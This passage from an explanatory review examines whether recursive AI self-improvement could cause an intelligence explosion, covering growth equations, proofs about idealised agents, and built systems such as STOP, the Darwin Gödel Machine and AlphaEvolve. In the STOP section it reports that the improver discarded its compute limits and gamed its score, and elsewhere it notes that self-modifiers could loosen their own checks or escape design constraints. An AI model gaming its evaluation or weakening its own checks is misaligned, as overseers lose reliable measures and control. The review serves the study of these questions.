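|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 256 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.3 billion | 3.875 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | a number with 309 digits | 3.996 | 12 |

In the first sequence, capability is finite at every date. The second has a singularity at year 4, because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, and by then capability has risen by 1 infinitely many times.

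Ord's general theorem gives two conditions for a singularity, both of them necessary. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must grow without limit from one generation to the next. Generation times can fall towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, a thousand generations take about 15 years and the total keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity. If it takes 2/n^2 years, the condition is met, because all the generations together take about 3.3 years.

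The idea goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, reaching a singularity after four years. The fixed-time sequence in the table has exactly the same doubling times, because its generations each take two years but contain one doubling, then two, then four. So we cannot tell from a list of doubling times whether a singularity is coming. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

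How far generation times can fall is then an empirical question. In Forethought's study of automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that training runs and experiments could get progressively faster, since better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past. Ord accepts that AI might cut generation times substantially but thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the current method of printing chips would take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI can rewrite the scaffold around a model (the program that calls the model and gives it tools) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

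Growth can still accelerate for a while if generation time has a minimum. Ord describes a plausible course of events if each generation improves capability by a constant factor. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling may be well below the limits of intelligence itself, since the available data, the type of chip or the family of algorithms could each stop progress earlier.

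This trajectory has no singularity. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is the normal case here, whereas it was impossible under the power-law differential equation.

### Testing for an explosion with power meters and benchmarks

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn these conditions into tests that the operator of a data centre could run. They prove that there is a singularity if the rate of improvement is at least a × I^p for some p above 1 and positive a, and that there is none if it is at most a × I^p with p no greater than 1 and a bounded. A third theorem brings in physical limits. It assumes that the rate of improvement is at most the product of two factors:

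dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × s(t)

Φ(I) describes how capability affects its own growth. The service rate s(t) is the lowest of three limits, set by electrical power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of the links that carry data in and out.

The power ceiling uses Landauer's principle, which gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase more than 10^29 bits a second, far more than today's chips can. To convert bits to capability, Jafari and colleagues multiply by the largest possible gain in capability per bit. Power meters don't measure this gain, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

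Even with that number, a cap on power excludes a singularity only if Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. If Φ(I) = I^1.5 and the service rate stays constant at 1, I again reaches infinity at year 2. The paper's analysis also shows that feedback through better algorithms can be enough for a singularity when all resources are frozen. So its physical limits do not show that a class of AIs with fixed hardware is non-explosive, because we would still have to know the exponent.

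A bounded exponent is not enough by itself to keep capability finite, either. In one of the paper's case studies, capital grows so fast that capital and computing power become infinite at a finite date. When p = 1, the logarithm of capability rises by at least the accumulated effect of computing power, which the paper calculates to be infinite by that date. Capability therefore becomes infinite too, although the paper classifies it as nonsingular whenever p is at most 1.

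The main test estimates p from benchmark scores. The operator plots the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability over a moving time window, and the slope is p. An alarm goes off if the slope exceeds 1 by more than statistical error can explain. Another test checks whether the computing power used for training is growing faster, relative to capital, than power supply and bandwidth could support. A third checks whether improvement stays under the ceiling Φ(I) × s(t). Jafari and colleagues don't apply any of these tests to data.

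A serious problem is that the paper treats a sustained failure to detect a p above 1, together with the check on the ceiling, as a certificate that there will be no singularity. If the estimate is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.25, the test does not reject a p of 1 or less at the usual 5 percent level, even though the best estimate is in the explosive range. Noisier data would make the test even less likely to detect a p above 1. A safer rule would require the whole margin of error to lie below 1.

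By the paper's formula, that rule would need about 620 independent readings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an exponent of 1.1, if the noise in the growth rate is as large as the spread in capability (both on logarithmic scales). At one reading a month, collecting them would take more than fifty years.

Whether growth accelerates also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Another commenter on Roth's post pointed out that if one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm is another measure that grows linearly. Ord partly answers this by noting that a singularity is still a singularity on the logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on the other.

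The slope test depends on the scale, although Jafari and colleagues claim that their slopes are unaffected by any rescaling of the individual benchmark losses that keeps their order. If we measure the logarithm of capability for the p = 1.5 curve, the slope is half that logarithm and stays below 1 for the first 15 of the 24 months before the singularity. Even adding 1 to every score can distort the result. If capability starts at 1 and grows exponentially, the slope should be exactly 1, but on the shifted scale it starts at 2.

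Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. One of Ord's examples is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used time horizon that tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, and Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the benchmark, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

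The last difficulty, which better measurements would not remove, is that a singularity depends on how f(I) behaves at all higher values of I. Returns that are strong today may later run out, and weak returns may become much stronger. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, although a slope above 1 is some evidence for it.

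### A finite rise can still be a fast one

A minimum generation time is enough to rule out a singularity, but not rapid growth. If the minimum is one day and each generation doubles capability, growth is at most exponential, but capability can still increase about a billionfold in 30 days. To limit the speed, a proof about a restricted class of designs would also have to limit the gain per generation. If each generation takes at least 30 days and improves capability by at most 10 percent, a year allows about twelve generations, and capability can roughly triple.

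Growth that accelerates without a singularity can be just as alarming. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, growth follows the formula e^(0.05t^2), with t in months. The measure stays finite at every date but rises more than 1,300-fold in the first year.

An exponent below 1 doesn't guarantee slow growth either, because the pace also depends on k. With p = 0.5 and k = 100 per year, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still rises about 2,600-fold in the first year. How large a rise would take an AI from human level to far beyond it depends on the capability scale, which these equations don't specify.

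Forecasts of an explosion's size are therefore about finite amounts of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in a podcast interview that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that AI might still make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the human rate.

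## Limits proved for idealised agents

The growth equations leave the question open because nobody knows how returns behave at levels of capability no AI has reached. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by modelling how an agent reasons. They define an ideal agent exactly and look for a limit that holds at every level of capability.

### Designers that fully understand what they build

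Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that a machine cannot design a more intelligent one if it knows the new machine's code and knows that the new machine believes only truths. (This is Samuel Alexander of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, not the blogger Scott Alexander.)

His agents list facts forever without acting or observing, in what he compares to an empty room. An agent's knowledge is everything on its list, and an agent is "mechanical" if a computer program could produce that list. The agents are idealised because they know every logical truth, draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, and are never wrong.

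To measure their intelligence, Alexander uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω + ω. Computer programs can stand for many of these:

- A program that prints nothing stands for 0.
- A program that prints only the text of that program stands for 1, a program that prints only the text of the program for 1 stands for 2, and so on.
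- A program that prints all of these in turn, forever, stands for ω.

A program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is also an ordinal notation. It stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose notation it recognises, so an agent that recognises the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but nothing further, scores ω. Alexander chose this measure because writing a program that goes beyond a whole pattern of earlier ones takes creativity and an ability to generalise. He conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last.

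One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other knows is true. Suppose A totally endorses B, and both know that a program that prints only notations is itself a notation. Then A must score higher than B:

1. Because A knows B's code, it knows a program n that prints exactly the notations B recognises.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that everything n prints really is a notation.
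3. So A knows that n is a notation too.
4. The ordinal that n stands for is the smallest one above everything B recognises, which is B's score. A recognises n, so A's score is higher.

A chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next must eventually end, because the scores fall at every step and a series of ordinals can't fall forever. A series that starts at ω must drop to a finite number at its next step, and from there it can only count down to 0. This conclusion isn't about intelligence, so it holds even if the scores are a poor measure of it. But the chain can still be very long, because the first drop from ω could be to a billion.

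Real AI systems act and observe, so Alexander proposes a thought experiment to connect them to the theorem. We order an AI to state only facts it knows about ordinals and about what other agents know, then cut off all its inputs. If it obeys, its statements define an ideal agent with a score. The AI may have learned things since its designer finished it, but only finitely many, and we could tell the designer what they were.

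The weak point is the step from designing a successor to endorsing it. Alexander reasons that a designer who wants an intelligent successor should make one that believes no mathematical falsehoods. That gives the designer a reason to aim for truthfulness, but the theorem requires it to know that the successor is truthful. Suppose A writes a program B that starts with everything A knows, plus A's code and the statement that A is truthful. If A is truthful, so is B. But B totally endorses A, so by Alexander's theorem B is more intelligent. A can build B; it just can't know for certain that B is truthful.

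Developers of trained networks are in a similar position. They have the complete code, including the numbers that training produced, but they don't know that the network is truthful, and existing networks sometimes assert false mathematics. The score also doesn't measure speed, since the agents have unlimited time to think. A successor could recognise fewer ordinals than its designer and still be far better at chemistry or programming.

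Alexander allows an exception for designers who collaborate. Suppose S and T each write half of a new system U and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither knows U's whole code, so neither totally endorses it, and U may be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which rules out an infinite chain of organisms in which each produces the next asexually. The exception is large, because an AI could apparently use it by copying itself and agreeing not to look at the copy's work.

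He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", which is fair. Membership in his restricted class of agents is hard to verify, because confirming that an AI is truthful would mean checking an endless list of statements. The class also lacks closure, because endorsement covers what a successor knows but not what it will build. An AI that built only successors it totally endorsed would have to reject any it merely had good evidence for trusting, and no developer works under that rule.

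### Agents that change themselves only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One routine deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the costs and rewards, and what the designers know about the environment. The goal is usually to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

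The searcher tests pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. When it finds a proof that rewriting now leads to more reward than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. It is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms and resources, and a machine with poor axioms might make no rewrites at all.

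Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms covering arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some improvements that would work, even if it has unlimited computing power. It must also ignore any improvement whose proof it can't find in the time and memory available. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong, because engineers in machine learning adopt changes that do well in tests, and hardly any of them wait for a proof.

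Requiring a proof doesn't limit how large or how fast the gains are. A single proved rewrite could make the machine a thousand times faster, and Schmidhuber presents the design as having no essential limits except those of computability. An engineer can easily tell whether a machine starts out in the class by checking whether a proof checker must approve each rewrite. But the machine may later replace that checker with a laxer one if it can prove that doing so would increase its expected utility, so the class isn't closed under self-modification.

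It is also doubtful that the machine would be useful. Its axioms about the environment can be very weak, such as the assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, but the weaker they are, the less the machine can prove about which changes will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that researchers actually built, drops the proof requirement and tests its changes instead.

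### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs has particular trouble trusting a successor that relies on the same proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building agents very like themselves, so that the same design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. The difficulty they found comes from a theorem about systems of axioms.

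Let T be a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can prove P itself. If T could prove that all its own proofs are correct, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove that its own proofs are always correct.

The trouble for a self-improving agent, A, goes like this:

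1. A takes an action only if T proves that the action serves A's goal.
2. A considers building B, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule with the same T.
3. A can't work out in advance everything B will do. It knows only that B will act when T proves that the action serves the goal.
4. To approve of B, A has to get from "T proves that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal", for actions it hasn't yet considered.
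5. A reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can take that step only for actions that it can already prove to be good. It can't approve of B in general.

The third step depends on the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent that could do this would already be as smart as its successor.

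A can approve of B if B uses a weaker system that T can prove correct. Suppose T0 is ordinary arithmetic, T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve of one that uses T2, which can approve of one that uses T1, but each successor uses a weaker system than its maker. Yudkowsky has compared the strength of the system to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide.

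Developers could easily work within this limit on self-improvement. A developer who wanted a thousand generations could start with T1000, because each extra assumption follows the same simple recipe. The last agents would still have ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to prove most of what an engineer needs. Each generation could also run faster than the last or find proofs more cleverly. The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successors' reasoning, and agents can lose some of that ability while becoming much more capable.

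Gödel machines have the same problem. Before a Gödel machine can replace itself with a slightly more efficient one, it has to prove that the new machine's later rewrites will be good, and those rewrites will depend on the same kind of proof.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use what they call the procrastination paradox to show that simply letting agents trust their own proofs is dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but may put this off today if it can prove that it will press the button later. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later still. If it trusts all such proofs, it concludes that it will eventually press the button, so it does nothing today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

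Researchers have found several partial ways round the obstacle:

- **Friendly environments.** Some proof-based agents can approve of similar successors if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that one kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events affect which, is such an environment.
- **A stronger starting point.** Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, programmed a rule that goes from "P is provable" to "P" in an existing theorem prover. To justify it, they assume that an extremely large kind of infinite set exists, which makes the system doing the trusting stronger than the one it trusts. This is one step of the ladder from T1 to T0, in working software.
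- **Probability instead of proof.** Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch theorems about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means doing what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

In the simplest of these probabilistic results, the agent picks its whole plan of action at once. Any plan in which the agent modifies itself has the same outward effects as some plan in which it doesn't, so if only outward effects matter, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every later choice in advance doesn't need to trust anybody.

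A more realistic agent picks one action at a time, but then it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, then has its memory of that choice erased and chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red in the other round, it will choose red in this one too. Such an agent might well want to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that such problems don't arise. Demski and colleagues object that this comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

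These researchers want AI to be able to improve itself without losing its goals, so they regard the Löbian obstacle as a problem to solve. Any success they have makes the obstacle less useful for ruling out an explosion. The obstacle also never applied to systems that accept changes without proof, including the trained networks developers use now. MIRI concedes in its summary of the research that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

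### Prediction with fixed chips and data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restricts the task instead of the agent. He starts from Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the earlier growth equation applies with p = 1, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, p is 0 and growth is only linear. A system that starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 1 per year reaches 11 after ten years.

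Which case applies to AI? Benthall argues that getting more intelligent in any field, AI design included, involves getting better at predicting things in it. If prediction resists improvement strongly enough, an AI can't explode by modifying itself. His ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability of each hypothesis with the data to give an updated probability. It can improve in only four ways:

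| What improves | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It can't be more accurate than perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior probabilities | The agent has no intelligent way to change them except by learning from data |
| Data | No known limit, but the agent has to get it from the world |

Better algorithms can improve a system's accuracy and speed, but each only up to a limit. After that, the system needs better chips or more informative data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings. If they get steadily harder to find, growth slows. Benthall himself says the argument is not decisive.

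The limits are real, and they apply to trained networks too, since no network can beat a perfect calculation from the same data and the best possible prior. But the argument depends on AI systems already being near those limits, which it doesn't show. Exact Bayesian calculation is often infeasible. With 100 true-or-false unknowns, there are about 10^30 combinations, and a computer checking 10^18 of them a second would need roughly 40,000 years. A shortcut might give nearly the same answer in a minute on the same computer. The room for better algorithms on fixed hardware could therefore be enormous, and the hardware limit in the table doesn't measure how much of it is left.

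Benthall's treatment of priors is also too strict for real AI. A network's architecture and training method act partly like a prior, because they make some patterns quicker to learn than others. Developers constantly change both and keep the changes that work. Benthall could point out that this is learning from data, but an AI could run the same tests on its own computer and generate plenty of the relevant data without collecting any from outside.

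AIs confined to a sealed computer with a fixed stock of data would form a class that people could recognise, and anything such an AI built inside would stay in the class as long as the seal held. These AIs could still do useful mathematics or programming. But developers keep buying chips and collecting data, so even a proof that sealed systems can't undergo an intelligence explosion would cover few of the AIs that developers build.

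### Speed, intelligence and an upper bound

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of simulated minds whose computers get faster. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add more inhabitants, each one stays as intelligent as before, although the society as a whole might get cleverer. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with limited information.

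Hutter says an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" on fixed hardware, even with better algorithms. This is the restricted class that seemed most natural at the start. He expects inventions, fashions and perhaps sudden collapses, much as in human societies, but he offers no calculation. His confidence may come partly from his definitions. He doubts that a program becomes more intelligent when it produces the same outputs faster, so he might count a thousandfold gain in software efficiency only as a gain in speed.

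The distinction would matter little to people outside the computer. Ten thousand simulated researchers working at a hundred times human speed would do a million researcher-years of work each year, even if none of them were more intelligent than a person. That would be enough to cause many of the problems people fear from a fast takeoff.

Hutter also argues that intelligence may have an upper bound. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a score between 0 and 1, which averages an agent's expected performance over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI is not computable, but real agents could get closer and closer to it.

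Games show why a bound might prevent an explosion. Anyone can learn a perfect strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and a computer a billion times faster can't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible continuation is far beyond any computer we have, so players can keep improving for a long time.

Agents with scores near the bound may still differ greatly. Suppose one program makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its tasks and another in 0.01 percent. Their success rates, 99 and 99.99 percent, are close, but the second makes serious mistakes a hundred times less often. Hutter considers a scale that shows this difference by converting an intelligence of I to 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1. He prefers the original scale for chess, where he thinks a tiny increase in score is a tiny increase in intelligence.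 But he concedes that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power.

We also can't tell from the bound how far below it people are. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the upper limit, and expects that machines could do better across a wider range of problems. But he can't rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals.

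Hutter's bound is better than all the other results in one respect, because it covers every agent and so meets all four conditions. But it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. The bound comes from how he and Legg defined their measure, as an average of scores between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1 whatever the agents are like.

In his analysis for Forethought, Ord mentions another kind of limit, on how fast capability can rise, either in absolute terms or as a percentage. That kind would be much more useful here, because a limit of 10 percent growth a year would prevent a fast takeoff even if capability had no ceiling. A ceiling at a thousand times human ability would still allow a fast takeoff.

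## Self-improving systems that have been built

The agents in those proofs are theoretical, but engineers have also built programs that improve parts of themselves. Each program has parts it can change, parts its designers keep fixed, and a test that determines which changes are kept. The point where a program stops improving is some evidence about systems with the same fixed parts, but much weaker evidence about systems without them.

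### A design meant to stay bounded

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an architecture called AERA for machines that have to keep learning after they leave the laboratory. An AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code containing a few goals, some basic commands and a little knowledge of what those commands do. It then builds up thousands of small rules of the form "if this happens, expect that". The system also uses these rules to plan. If the second event is a goal, it can try to bring about the first.

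When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds that no rule had predicted, the system searches the events just before it for ones that might explain the outcome and turns them into new rules. These rules are guesses, so the system tracks how often each one predicts correctly and deletes those that do badly. The improvement is recursive in a modest sense, because better rules lead to better plans, which direct the system's attention to more relevant events, from which it learns better rules.

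Two parts stay fixed. One is the executive, the program that runs the rules and schedules the work. The other is the part that manages the system's motivations. Nivel and colleagues kept it fixed because a system that could rewrite it might escape its designers' constraints.

In tests, a prototype watched two people, shown as avatars, hold a conversation, and then took over either person's role. In the first experiment, one person told the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. After watching for about two and a half minutes, the prototype could play both parts without mistakes. The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. After about 20 hours of watching, the prototype again made no mistakes.

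These results don't show where the gains would have stopped. The task was to imitate people, so the prototype had finished once it matched them, and the experiments didn't measure whether its learning sped up. AERA lets a system model its own operation, and Nivel and colleagues suggest that a system could use this to compile its most reliable rules into faster machine code, but the prototype didn't use self-modelling to control itself. "Bounded" refers mainly to the system's goals, constraints and resources. A system with fixed goals could still become more capable very quickly, so the designers' control over its goals doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

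### Programs that rewrite the code around a model

Later systems differ in which parts can change. They use a large language model whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen, and the model can rewrite only its scaffold.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, they could also give it its own code:

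I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û is the average result an improver gets on a set of ordinary tasks. The old improver appears twice in the equation because it is both the tool and the thing the tool works on.

In the main test, a program had to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them mislabelled. The rule labelled each string of ten bits according to whether some subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, although single runs sometimes got worse. An improver that had gone through four rounds also beat the original on five tasks it had never been tuned for. On one of them, finding solutions to logical formulas, it scored 75 percent and the original scored 21 percent. On another, it scored 22.1 and the original scored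 20.6.

Repeated self-improvement made the results worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This looks a little like Yudkowsky's threshold, below which an AI gains nothing from working on itself. But three models are little evidence, and being able to improve a scaffold falls far short of an explosion. The task also could not have shown an explosion, since ten bits allow only 1,024 possible rules and accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

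Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote the limits on computing into the improver's own prompt, but in later rounds the improver dropped those instructions and tried to game the score. They then moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver couldn't edit. This matters for closure because the systems in a safe class must not be able to edit the restriction that defines it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

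Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
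2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. If the new agent can still edit code, it takes a coding test and joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language model, the archive, the rule for picking parents and the benchmark all stay fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it had risen from 14 to 38 percent. The Polyglot figure comes from the same 50 tasks that the system used to compare its agents, and the best of dozens of agents on a small test usually owes part of its score to luck. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The paper's abstract gives the full-benchmark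 result, which is the better one to quote. The SWE-bench result is probably somewhat high too, because it comes from tasks that guided the search, at most 200 of them.

To test whether this was self-improvement or just a long search, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent did all the modifying and never got better at it. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents, which an intelligence explosion requires. The agents learned fairly ordinary techniques: viewing a file by line number, replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, and attempting a task several times and picking the best attempt. The last of these also uses more computing on each task.

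Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks with two rounds running at a time, or roughly eight hours a round. Even when a system changes only its scaffold, the time needed to produce each generation includes the time spent testing it.

Most later systems can change some of the parts that this one kept fixed. It assumed that an agent that codes well will also produce good offspring. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead evaluates an agent by its "clade", all the agents descended from it. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents lets agents edit even the procedure that produces the modifications, with gains in several domains according to *Hyper Algorithm Design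 Agent* (2026).

*Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps its coding agents fixed and evolves only the guidance and skills they use. Each round of evolution takes 40 to 60 minutes. If gains at this level run out quickly, as Ord expects, the main effect of such short rounds will be that the system plateaus sooner.

### What a plateau with a frozen model means

If the language model and the computing budget for each task stay fixed, there is a highest score that any scaffold can achieve. A system that can change only its scaffold may approach that score but can't exceed it. If its gains stop, the system has either come close to the limit or got stuck further below it, and we can't tell which from the plateau alone.

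A new model has a new S. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run, changed the model inside it and left the rest alone:

| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 left the original agent's score unchanged but raised the evolved agent's by almost ten points. Each score on 200 tasks is uncertain by about three points, so the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much, but the better model does seem to have helped more with the better scaffold. If that holds generally, a system that improved both could go well beyond what scaffold changes alone can achieve.

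Systems with a frozen model and an editable scaffold are in some ways a good restricted class. They are clearly useful, and anyone with access to the weights can easily verify membership by checking that the weights haven't changed. It is harder to ensure that the systems stay in the class when they modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which can express any program, including one that trains a new model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left such training to future work because it is expensive and complicated. Their agents stayed in the class because they ran in a sandbox with time limits and had no large stock of chips.

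The worst problem with studying only agents that change their own scaffolds is that AI developers also keep training new models. Even if someone proved that the gains from scaffold changes always fade, we would still know little about what happens when agents help to train the next model.

### AlphaEvolve and the one percent

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system whose improvements do reach the model. A user supplies a program and an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program. Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps a varied set of good versions to show the models next time. The program changes during a run, while the evaluator and the Gemini models stay fixed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to mathematics, notes that the evaluator typically comes from the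 user.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important piece of Gemini's software 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind says the models that AlphaEvolve helped train more efficiently include the ones it runs on. Faster training doesn't improve a model that has already been trained, so only later versions benefit.

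Software that runs 23 percent faster needs about 19 percent less time for the same work, so if the speedup shortened the whole training run by 1 percent, the software must have taken up only about 5 percent of that run. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5 percent. If every new generation of models cut training time by a further 1 percent, halving it would take 69 generations. The feedback exists, but a loop this weak would be hard to notice among the gains from ordinary engineering.

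The effect on engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such software from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips and reported that it had found better rules for managing cached data in two days instead of months. The publication gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

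AlphaEvolve's work on chips is a problem for the idea that fixed hardware defines a safe class. Even when confined to a fixed set of machines, AlphaEvolve can propose a circuit for the next set. People have to check the circuit and a factory has to make it, which takes far longer than a software update, but the result can still be a system outside the class.

AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics suggests that its search often stops at results people had already reached. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in 20 percent. Some of those known results may be the best possible, in which case it could not have improved on them.

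AlphaEvolve also depends on evaluations that take little enough computing to repeat many times. The system's technical white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, says it is feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on each new candidate. That is plenty for timing a piece of software, but far too little to train a leading language model from scratch and test whether it is a better researcher.

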